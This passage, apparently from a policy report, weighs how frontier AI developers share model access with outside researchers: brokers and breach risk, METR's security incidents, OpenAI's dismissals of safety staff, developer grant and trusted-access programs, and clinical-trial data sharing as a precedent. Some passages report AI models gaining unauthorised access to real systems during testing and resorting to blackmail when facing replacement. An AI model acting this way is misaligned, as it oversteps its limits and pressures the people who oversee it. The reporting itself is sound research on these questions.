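|---|---|---|
| In-house program with 200 researchers | 18% | Does not apply |
| Intermediary whose ten staff do the work | 1% | 17% |
| Broker that gives 200 researchers the same access | 19% | None, since the risk is already higher |
| Broker whose vetting halves each researcher's risk | 10% | 9% |

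A breach at the intermediary could also do more damage than a leak by one researcher, who probably holds only the data for a single project. If a researcher's leak costs the developer $10 million and a breach costs $50 million, the in-house program has an expected loss of $2 million a year. The ten-person intermediary matches that loss if its chance of a breach is only 3.8 percent.

The figures are invented, and real leaks would not be fully independent. Attackers might use the same trick on all the researchers, or exploit a flaw in the interface the researchers share. The result for the intermediary also depends on how many developers it serves, because each new developer's secrets make it more attractive to thieves.

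If an intermediary serves several developers, one breach could expose them all. Suppose five developers each run an in-house program with an 18 percent chance of a leak each year. If the programs are independent, the chance that all five suffer a leak in the same year is about one in 5,000. If they all use one intermediary with a 5 percent chance of a breach each year, the chance that all five are exposed is at least one in 20. Each developer is still safer with the intermediary, where its risk is about 6 percent a year, provided a breach does it no more harm than an ordinary leak. A government worried about a hostile state stealing every leading model at once might prefer the separate programs.

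Charnock and colleagues point out that assessors who work with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. For example, an assessor who has seen one company fix a training problem may ask the next company a question that reveals the solution. University researchers could do this too, but an assessor that works with every leading developer has more opportunities.

### Two near-misses at METR

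METR's 2026 security incidents are the best-documented evidence about the risk of a breach at an assessor. According to METR (2026), the first began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in the software silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its key to a developer's public models and got it. The attacker used about $600,000 in credits over the next three weeks.

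METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing that heavy use didn't stand out. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that type of key.

In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its public services and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for searching its test data. The database behind the tool was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive model data, which a bug made reachable. The hackers tried the tool in passing, and METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug, and METR paid a reward for the report.

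METR keeps sensitive data behind internal barriers. These seem to have worked in March, because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to sensitive data. They helped less in May, because the sensitive data was already outside them. METR's account does not name the developers whose data was in the database, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the same spring and includes its work with four companies' internal models.

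A developer can't determine from these incidents whether METR's annual risk of a breach is above or below 17 percent, because an organisation with exactly that risk would still avoid a breach in about five years out of six. But the incidents show that attackers consider an assessor worth targeting and that ordinary mistakes can leave it vulnerable. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts to its keys where possible. It also published a detailed account of its mistakes, which other developers and assessors can learn from.

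An assessor's mistakes can also let a model reach systems it should not, a risk that a developer would miss if it compared only the chances of a leak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, reported on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let the models reach the internet.

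Most of the recommended safeguards are standard security practice. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, give each evaluator only the access the task requires, record every session and make accounts expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues also recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Secrets can also reach an assessor through the developer's own staff, who may disagree with their employer about what they are allowed to share. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

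Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR.

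In a joint letter on October 8, the three researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied telling The Information about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model would be hard to monitor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI gave her a different reason for firing her, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

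OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR or given details. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. Korbak may have broken a rule while doing his job in good faith, especially if nobody had told him exactly what METR was allowed to know.

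The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whichever side is right. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs will probably say less to an assessor, or ask a lawyer before answering. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI continued to work with METR, which was among its November pilots. It did restrict Apollo's contact with employees, though perhaps only for security reasons.

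Employees who share information with an assessor also have little legal protection. American trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but an assessor such as METR is neither. A written list of what employees may share would protect them from accidental violations and make it harder for a developer to punish them for helping an assessor.

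### Secrets and embarrassments

A developer that invokes secrecy may be protecting a real secret, hiding an embarrassing finding or doing both. METR's classification shows why the two motives are hard to separate. Its most sensitive category includes information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR has good reason to guard an incident report, because it may describe a flaw that attackers could still use, but incidents are also among the things a company would least like to publish.

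On September 9, three weeks before the dismissals became public, US Senator Blumenthal published a letter asking OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period, whether that data covered the takeover of the German wiki, and whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood Research anything they requested (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). These questions do not prove that OpenAI hid anything. A limited period may keep an investigation manageable, but it can also exclude the worst events.

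The legal definition of a trade secret is one way to test a developer's claim to secrecy. If an assessor finds that a model deceives users in 5 percent of test conversations, that figure would probably be a weak trade secret, because a rival could use it in advertising but not to build a better model. A description of the training change that reduced the deception would be a much stronger one. But confidentiality agreements usually cover more than trade secrets, so a developer can often enforce silence without showing that a rival would benefit from the information. Outsiders could ask the developer to say publicly whether it is relying on trade-secret law or only on the contract.

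They could also ask whether the assessor can publish the finding without the technical details. A developer that lets an assessor report that its monitoring missed a dangerous behaviour, but withholds instructions for evading the monitoring, is acting as a security-minded company would. If it objects to the finding itself, or still objects after fixing the flaw, security is a less convincing reason. Redactions on competitive grounds may need to last longer, because a training method can stay valuable for years.

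An assessor with many findings could check whether the developer asks it to withhold unfavourable ones more often than favourable ones. Suppose it has 20 of each, with similar amounts of technical detail, and the developer asks it to withhold 15 unfavourable findings and 5 favourable ones. Secrecy alone would not easily explain the difference. The developer could answer that unfavourable findings more often reveal weaknesses to attackers, so the assessor should leave unfixed flaws out of the comparison. The assessor could publish the totals without revealing any withheld material, if its contract allowed it.

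## What developers gain from running their own programs

A developer that lets a broker choose researchers loses whatever it gained by choosing them itself (P in the first section's comparison). Developers' own programs show what they value. Anthropic aims to give a verified security professional a model with reduced safeguards within two days, while a safety researcher who just misses one of OpenAI's review dates can wait more than four months for $1,000 of credit.

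### Grants and fellowships

OpenAI accepts applications to its Researcher Access Program all year but reviews them only in March, June, September and December. Applicants must work at a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff confirm that the applicant and institution are genuine and judge whether the proposal fits the program's priorities. Successful applicants get up to $1,000 in credits to spend on publicly available models within a year. The credits arrive four to six weeks after the review ends.

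Anthropic's program is for alignment and safety work that the company considers high priority, and it usually gives $1,000. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, staff review applications on the first Monday of each month and sometimes receive thousands in a week. They can reject anyone for any reason and don't reply to those they reject. The program excludes unreleased models, which Anthropic keeps for a very small number of testing partners.

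Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's grant exempts researchers from the company's usage rules. If OpenAI suspends an account over safety research, the researcher can appeal. Anthropic enforces its rules against grant holders as it does against anyone else, but an employee who already works closely with a researcher can request an exemption for them. Researchers who study jailbreaks can also apply to Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding flaws.

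Google's nearest equivalent, the Gemini Academic Program, offered faculty, staff and doctoral students credits and higher usage limits in 2025.

Anthropic's fellowships give much more support to fewer people. Fellows spend four months on a project that an Anthropic mentor pitched to them. Each gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 in total, which is sixty times the usual researcher grant. Fellows don't necessarily get deeper access, though. Anthropic told applicants for its mid-2026 cohorts that they would mainly use outside tools such as open models and public interfaces.

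### Trusted access for security and biology

In 2026 both companies also ran trusted-access programs, which give vetted professionals access to models with fewer safeguards. To show why this access is needed, OpenAI gives the example of a defender who asks a model to write an attack for an already published software flaw, in order to check whether a repair works. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses or flags the request and may point the user to the trusted-access program.

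Anthropic started by picking organisations itself. In April, under Project Glasswing, it gave them Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The recipients were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company committed up to $100 million in credits. It added about 150 organisations in June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations whose code attackers could exploit with catastrophic results, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people.

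In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three tiers, announced in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. An individual applying for the lowest tier, Defense Access, shows a government identity document, describes the security work and accepts the terms. An organisation must also confirm that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, which covers authorised attacks, the controls include background checks and company-controlled devices, and the applicant must prove its expertise. After approval, an administrator usually has to turn on access for specific staff. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out these steps and the limits in the table.

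| Program | Who can apply | What they get | Review time | Published number admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher access | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits, public models | Quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks | No figure |
| Anthropic researcher access | Safety and alignment researchers | Usually $1,000 in credits, public models | Monthly review | No figure |
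| Anthropic fellowship | People with strong technical skills, no degree needed | Stipend, mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing | Rolling applications | More than 200 since early 2025 |
| Project Glasswing | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Mythos Preview and credits | No figure | About 200 organisations by June 2026 |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Fewer safeguards for defensive work | Two-day target | No figure |
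| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Fewer safeguards for authorised attacks | Two-week target, currently longer | No figure |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users each | Fewest restrictions | No target; reviewed with the US government | No figure |

OpenAI's cyber program also accepts individuals and organisations. According to Botcrawl, the company said in April that it hoped to reach thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

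Access for biology is narrower. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, to organisations with business agreements and has a separate plan for US university labs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. In August Anthropic was still blocking professional biology questions on its Fable models. It was also working with the US government on a scheme to give life scientists access to its more powerful Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants.

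### Choosing questions and recruiting staff

A grant program lets a developer influence what outsiders study without forbidding anything. Suppose a doctoral student has one idea that fits the company's priorities and another, about how the company's chatbot affects lonely users, that doesn't. The student could get a $1,000 grant for the first project but would have to pay for the second. OpenAI particularly wants to support researchers with little money, who are probably the most likely to change topics for a grant of this size.

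The fellowship steers research more directly, because mentors propose the projects. Anthropic said in 2024 that its earlier collaborations had shown that supporting newcomers could speed up work on its safety priorities. It is reasonable for a company to fund this, and the results can help everyone. But a question is unlikely to become a fellowship project if no mentor wants to pursue it.

Fellowships also bring in staff. Anthropic reports that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. At that rate, it spends roughly $170,000 on fellows' computing per hire, plus stipends and mentors' time. It gets four months of research from each fellow and a much better test of each candidate than an interview. If a broker placed the same people, rival developers could assess them too, and Anthropic would lose its head start in recruiting them.

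USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, lists tracks for the January 2027 cohort in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, as well as in AI safety. Research on these subjects could also help Anthropic build more capable models. Fellows who hope Anthropic will hire them have a reason not to embarrass it, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

### Early findings and usage records

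When a developer runs its own program, its mentors can see useful results months before publication. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, and the company made it a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. A broker could require researchers to report flaws promptly, but mentors who talk with researchers every week also hear about half-finished ideas and failed experiments, which rarely reach a formal report.

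Developers also learn from how people use their models. Anthropic logs most activity in its cyber program to detect misuse, though some customers are exempt. It also says that it is still refining its safeguards so that they block legitimate work less often. When a safeguard blocks a verified defender's authorised task, the company has a fairly reliable example of a false alarm, whereas the same request from an anonymous account would be harder to interpret.

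If a broker managed access, a developer that hosted the model would still see researchers' requests but might not know who sent them or why. The missing information would make the records less useful for improving safeguards. Withholding it would also protect researchers who are testing the developer's claims, because a company that knows which requests are part of a test can train its model to pass. The EU Code gives outside evaluators similar protection by limiting the use of test runs, but ordinary grant holders have that protection only if the Code covers them as evaluators.

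### Speed and goodwill

Glasswing shows how quickly a company can act on its own authority. Within eight weeks of the first announcement, it had grown to about 200 organisations. By June, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic separately scanned open-source software and estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By October, the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

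An independent body founded in April could hardly have vetted 200 organisations by June. But running a program in-house is not enough to make it fast, since the slow researcher programs are in-house too. The difference is partly that checking an identity takes less time than reading a research proposal, and the rest is probably due to how many staff a company assigns to the work.

The programs also win goodwill and customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that security companies and other organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. It also noted that selective access lets developers limit dangerous uses and still sell their best models. Glasswing members pay for the model once their credits run out. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another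 $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

Both companies make much larger offers to scientists who use AI as a tool. Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in August and offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, while OpenAI plans to give 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT, according to R&D World. A research lab that builds its work around a free product may later pay for it. A broker that distributed the access would get some of the scientists' gratitude.

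### The power to stop

OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks that is necessary to protect its services or business. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw cyber access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. These powers let a company stop a suspected attack before it has proof. But losing access can ruin an honest researcher's project, and researchers who know this may avoid tests that look suspicious.

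OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also requires most customers to cover third-party claims if someone misuses their access. A university or drug company could pay far more than the researcher in the earlier hospital example. A developer can therefore get some of a broker's financial protection by admitting only institutions, though this excludes independent researchers.

Even an in-house program can be partly outside the developer's control. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, and in 2026 the government ordered it to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

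### What researchers have lacked since 2023

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that researchers had dropped some projects because they couldn't study the most capable models closely enough. In other cases, researchers could observe a behaviour but not explain it, because they knew too little about how the developer had built the model.

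Research into how models work needed some of the deepest access, often including the ability to change a model's internal values and observe the effects. Bucknall and Trager recommended a research interface with fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, and groups of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. It would also keep old model versions available so that researchers could repeat experiments after the developer released a new model.

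A year later, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found many of the same gaps at six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The study, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, used documents and interviews with outside researchers. Researchers often couldn't get versions of models that hadn't been through safety training, or examine the filters around a model. Developers shared nothing about how people used their products, and they withheld training data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

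A few assessors now get much deeper access, and security professionals can now apply for reduced safeguards through a published process. But ordinary grant holders have mostly not benefited from these improvements. OpenAI's grants were already capped at $1,000 when it reopened the program in February 2025, and Anthropic's don't cover fine-tuning, which it offers only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service.

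Information about training remains scarce. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, gave OpenAI one point out of 29 for its disclosures about training data and computing. OpenAI earned that point by explaining how website owners could block its web crawler. It scored zero for naming outside organisations with direct access to its training data. The index measures public disclosure, so it could miss confidential access, but confidential access doesn't help researchers outside the arrangement.

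In online discussions in mid-2026, some safety researchers reported that Anthropic's newer safeguards, which postdate both early studies, were blocking their experiments, including work on how to control AI systems. The cyber and biology schemes are not designed for these researchers, but Anthropic said in June that it would prioritise safety testers, among others, when it expanded Glasswing.

### Testing the charge of favouritism

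Harrington and Vermeulen called developers gatekeepers who could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers believed it helped to know an employee. Anthropic's rules partly confirm this, because a researcher needs a close collaborator at the company to ask for an exemption from the usage policy. The rule has an innocent reason, which is that a colleague can vouch for the researcher, but it excludes equally careful researchers who have no contacts there.

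Commercial ties can also affect who gets access. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, only selected institutions with service agreements are eligible. OpenAI named Amgen and Moderna among GPT-Rosalind's early customers. The requirement may reflect caution as much as a preference for paying customers, since companies with legal departments and security staff are easier to hold to strict terms.

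Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They also make software and hardware that much of the world depends on, and Google is one of Anthropic's main rivals, so their selection is weak evidence of favouritism. The second group is harder to judge because Anthropic declined to name its members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Naming a power company might help attackers choose a target, but Anthropic could have published how many organisations applied and how it ranked them.

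Developers can partly answer doubts about their programs' independence by pointing to published research. Over 65 percent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowships. In one study, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. A company that wanted only flattering results would not advertise such a finding. But the finding also applied to rivals' models and supported Anthropic's argument that AI is dangerous. Findings that embarrassed Anthropic alone would be stronger evidence of the program's independence.

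Nobody outside the company knows why the remaining fellows haven't published. Some may still be working, and others may have found nothing interesting.

Information about rejected applicants would be better evidence of whether a company favours people who haven't criticised it. Suppose the company has money for 40 proposals and reviewers judge 200 good enough to fund, half of them from its public critics. If it funds 35 non-critics and five critics, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A company could avoid suspicion of bias altogether by drawing lots among the qualified proposals. Anthropic receives thousands of applications in a busy week and probably rejects some good ones already, so a lottery might not make its selections much worse.

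### Whether insiders do the job better

Developers can argue that their own staff know the systems best. An employee may recognise that a strange result came from a filter and not from the model, which could save a researcher weeks of work. Staff can also judge which safeguard a project needs switched off. But outsiders misread some results because developers don't tell them which filters are running, and publishing that information would help more researchers than private advice.

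Knowing the model helps much less in judging whether an applicant is trustworthy. Anthropic already relies on outsiders for part of that judgment. A security firm applying for Red Team Access can prove its competence with an accreditation from CREST, an industry body that certifies penetration testers, or with full membership in an international forum of incident-response teams. AI safety researchers have no equally established credential, and a broker could provide one.

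The developers' second argument is that an outside broker would be slower. A new broker would be slower, and one that had to refer every difficult case back to the developer would add a step. An established broker could approve researchers in advance, which might make it faster than a quarterly review. Anthropic itself wrote in April that an independent third-party body "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. Harrington and Vermeulen had asked policymakers for something similar to cover research in general.

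### Which research suits which route

In-house grants work well for small black-box studies of released models. In the earlier example of shared vetting, checking one researcher cost $1,000, as much as the grant itself. A broker's full checks would make little sense at that price for a project that any paying customer could run. These researchers mainly need protection from account bans and a reply to their applications.

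A fellowship suits work on new safeguards, because the researcher needs frequent help from the developer's engineers and the developer wants the safeguard to work. Trusted access suits urgent defensive work, where a delay of a few months could leave important software open to attack.

The developer's interests are less helpful when the research might show that its claims are wrong. A contracted or embedded assessor is better placed to check an unreleased model or a company's internal practices, because only a few people need to see the confidential information and they can stay long enough to understand it. A government body has an advantage when the tests depend on classified information, such as weapons details.

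A broker would most help studies that compare several developers' models, repeat a developer's published experiments, or address questions that no company wants to fund. To extend its study to several models, the university team in the first section would need similar access to the internals of each. Today it would have to persuade each company separately, and a refusal from one would leave that company's models out of the comparison.

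## Why drug companies joined data-sharing platforms before the law required it

Medical researchers once had a similar problem to that university team. To compare drugs from several manufacturers, they had to ask each manufacturer for its clinical trial data, and any of them could refuse. Since 2013, drug companies have listed thousands of trials on shared platforms, where one application can cover several companies. Some have let a university decide who gets the data, which no frontier developer has done with access to its models.

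### What trial data contain and why companies guarded them

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers. Journals usually publish only a summary of the results, such as the average change in blood pressure, and not the individual participant data, which are the records of what happened to each volunteer. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* (Zarin and Tse, 2016) describes how researchers turn these records into a summary. They sort the entries on each patient's form into standard codes, decide whom to count and how to handle missing values, and then add up the results. An outsider who gets only the coded data can redo the calculations but can't check whether the original entries were coded correctly.

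The coding mattered in Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in depressed adolescents run by the company that is now GSK. The original 2001 paper implied that the drug was safe and effective. In 2015, independent researchers re-analysed the trial, using the original forms for 34 percent of its 275 participants. They judged that the company's team had used labels such as "mood lability" for some events that should have been coded as suicidality, and concluded that the trial had not shown the drug to be safe or effective.

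GSK already knew that outside researchers could raise safety concerns about a drug using only summaries of trial results. New York's attorney general sued the company over its Paxil trials in 2004, and GSK agreed in the settlement to post such summaries online. In 2007 two researchers used them in an analysis of Avandia (rosiglitazone), GSK's best-selling diabetes drug. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* recounts that the analysis covered 42 trials, many of them unpublished, and linked the drug to 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack. The US regulator put a boxed warning on the drug that year. A large trial by GSK later failed to settle whether Avandia raised the risk of heart attacks, because too few patients had them.

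Companies also had more respectable reasons for keeping trial data secret. Patients had agreed to take part in only one study, and a careless release could identify them. A poor re-analysis could discourage people from taking a useful medicine. Rivals could learn at which doses and in which patient groups a drug had failed.

### How a review panel handles a request

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project has the best-documented procedure of the data-sharing platforms. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes its rules and first results. Several of the paper's authors worked for the two companies that supplied the data, and others ran the project, so they had an interest in presenting it favorably.

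A researcher picks trials from a public list and submits a plan. Clinical researchers at Yale judge whether the plan has a scientific purpose and whether the data can answer its question, without seeing who applied or who is paying. The company doesn't see the applicant's name either. It checks whether the data exist in a form it can anonymise and whether it is already doing a similar analysis. Yale then decides on the request and posts both assessments online.

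The researcher's institution signs an agreement not to identify patients, pass the data on, or use it in a lawsuit or for profit. Access lasts a year and is renewable. For Johnson & Johnson's trials, the researcher usually works on a secure platform that allows analysis but not downloading. The researcher reports notable safety findings to the company, which must legally report them to regulators. A summary of the results goes online even if no journal publishes them.

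### Who moved first

| Date | Companies and platforms | Regulators, courts and campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | | The European Medicines Agency starts releasing documents on request |
| June to August 2011 | Medtronic agrees to give Yale its trials of a bone-growth product | A surgeons' journal and US senators question those trials |
| July to October 2012 | GSK promises to share patient-level data | GSK pleads guilty and pays $3 billion in the United States |
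| November 2012 to January 2013 | | The European agency says it will publish trial data; the AllTrials campaign starts |
| May 2013 | GSK opens ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | |
| June to July 2013 | Trade bodies publish sharing principles | The European agency publishes a draft policy |
| January 2014 | Other companies join GSK's site; Johnson & Johnson signs with Yale | The European policy is still a draft |
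| October 2014 | Johnson & Johnson's first data become available | The European agency adopts a narrower policy |
| July 2018 | Vivli, a nonprofit platform, launches | Leading medical journals require a data-sharing statement |

Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, shared its trial data before the drug companies did. In June 2011 a journal for spine surgeons accused researchers with financial ties to the company of underreporting the harms of its bone-growth product. Two months later Medtronic agreed to give Yale the data from all trials of the product, published or not, and to pay for two independent analyses. Both came out in June 2013 and found little or no clinical advantage over an ordinary bone graft. Medtronic then let other researchers apply for the data, but only four did, and it ended the scheme in 2015.

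In July 2012, GSK agreed to a $3 billion settlement over conduct that included promoting Paxil for children and failing to give the US regulator safety data on Avandia. That October, it promised to share patient-level data through an independent panel. No rule required GSK or Medtronic to do this, although European regulators had been arguing publicly for more open trial data since at least the spring of 2012.

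Pressure on the rest of the industry was growing at the same time. Since 2009, reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, had been asking Roche for the full reports of its trials of Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled at great expense. Roche handed them over in 2013. The reviewers found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The AllTrials campaign, which began in January 2013, asked companies to register every trial and report its methods and results. It didn't ask for patient-level data, which GSK had promised to share.

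Most other companies moved only after the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, announced its plans. In November 2012 the agency said it would start publishing trial data in 2014, and its draft policy of June 2013 covered patient-level data. The European and American trade bodies responded in July with a joint commitment to share data. According to *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022), the commitment was conditional on protecting patients' privacy, respecting national regulators, and keeping companies' incentives to invest in research.

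GSK opened ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com for its own trials on May 7, 2013, and other companies joined in January 2014, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Data Sharing One Year Later*. Johnson & Johnson signed an agreement with Yale the same month.

The European agency adopted only part of the rule the companies expected. Its October 2014 policy covered companies' written reports on trials and left patient-level data for a second stage, which still had no date when Siebert and colleagues published in 2022. Medical journals also ended up requiring less than was first proposed. In January 2016 their editors' committee proposed requiring authors to share patient-level data within six months of publication, as *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* recounts. The rule that took effect in July 2018 required only a statement about data sharing, and an author can comply by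 stating that the data are unavailable.

### Weighing the motives

Medtronic, GSK and Johnson & Johnson each acted within about three months of a scandal. A company that has lost public trust gains more from using an outside decision-maker than from making another promise. Johnson & Johnson agreed in November 2013 to pay more than $2.2 billion over its marketing of the antipsychotic Risperdal and other drugs, and in January 2014 it gave Yale authority over its trial data. By 2018, 25 of the 270 trials on Yale's list were for Risperdal, more than for any other product.

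But scandal can't be the whole explanation, because at least one company in similar trouble fought disclosure. Abbott agreed in May 2012 to pay $1.5 billion over its marketing of an epilepsy drug. Its pharmaceutical business became AbbVie, which sued in 2013 to stop the European agency from releasing the company's trial reports.

The evidence that companies wanted to head off stricter rules is more direct. A memo from the two trade bodies, leaked in July 2013, laid out a plan to have patient groups voice concern about the European proposal. The same week, the bodies published their own principles, which let each company decide how to share instead of having a regulator decide for all of them, as the European proposal would have done. This motive fits the companies that joined in 2014 better than it fits Medtronic, which acted before there was a proposal to resist.

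The effect of rivals' example is harder to isolate, because several companies adopted GSK's site as soon as it opened to them, the same month the industry's principles took effect. GSK had at least removed one excuse for not sharing data, since a company could now join a working platform instead of designing one.

Handling costs better explain why drug companies used shared platforms than why they shared data at all. According to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, the US National Cancer Institute spent about $130,000 adapting its platform for two cancer-screening trials to hold other studies. Adding the first one cost only about $17,000. Drug companies could expect a similar saving from using one platform for many trials. But refusing every request would have been cheaper still, and the companies paid the whole cost of YODA and charged researchers nothing.

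Scientific return seems to have been the weakest motive. Johnson & Johnson heard about outsiders' ideas early, and two requests turned into joint projects with the company. But by August 2018, only 11 of the 82 projects with access to its data had produced a paper. Ohmann, Moher and colleagues reviewed 98 studies and other sources on data sharing in *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*. They found that few had looked at its real impact, and those that did used substitutes such as citation counts.

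### What researchers received

Few researchers used the platforms at first. The Duke Clinical Research Institute studied three platforms in 2016, including one it ran for Bristol-Myers Squibb. Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016) reports that researchers had requested 505 of the 3,255 trials the platforms offered. Of 113 projects with signed agreements, five were meant to check a trial's main result, and one had led to a publication.

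Use has grown since then. Researchers published two papers using Vivli's data in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*. Vivli's *A global clinical research data sharing platform* now reports more than 600 in total.

Getting data can take a long time. *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a 2026 paper on a Roche cancer drug, reports that approval for Roche's data on Vivli usually takes two to five months. Siebert and colleagues waited a median of 253 days from request to data. In one case, they requested data from three trials through YODA in May 2020, learned in March 2021 that the data had become available, and received it that October.

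Their study is also the best test of what companies do when someone wants to check their work. They randomly picked 62 trials that had supported new drug approvals in Europe between 2017 and 2019, and asked the sponsors for the data. They got data for ten. Of the 52 trials whose data they didn't get, 13 had extension studies still under way, and for nine the sponsor cited confidentiality. Forty of the 52 belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy.

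All ten re-analyses supported the original conclusions. That may not hold for other trials, because companies may have been more willing to share the ones they were most confident in. Siebert and colleagues cite a survey in which 97 percent of trial researchers would share data for a study combining several trials, but only 73 percent would share it for a re-analysis of their own trial.

Re-analyses that challenge a sponsor are rare, partly because few people attempt re-analyses at all. Siebert and colleagues found only three among 88 publications from three large platforms. The re-analysis of Study 329 challenged the original findings, as did one suggesting that TORCH, a GSK trial of a lung-disease inhaler, had overstated the drug's effect. The third, of a trial of a Johnson & Johnson heart catheter, agreed with the original. This sample does not show how often trials are wrong, because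 critics already suspected Study 329 before it was re-analysed.

Outsiders have also found problems by combining trials. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) used patient-level data from 33 trials on GSK's site, covering 21,156 people. Earlier reviewers had analysed 29 of the trials from GSK's summaries, and 26 of those had more heart attacks than the summaries showed. Patients on rosiglitazone had 33 percent higher odds of heart attack, heart failure or death. That result depends on comparing patients within each trial, because when all the trials are simply added together, the rate was about 2.3 percent with or without the drug. A company that fears outside analysis can point to how much the choice of method affects the result, but outsiders could not test that choice without the patient records.

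GSK was the first large drug company to share its trial data, so it has received the best-known challenges. Companies that joined later could see that sharing had caused GSK some embarrassment over old drugs but had not ruined it.

### Platforms with and without a company veto

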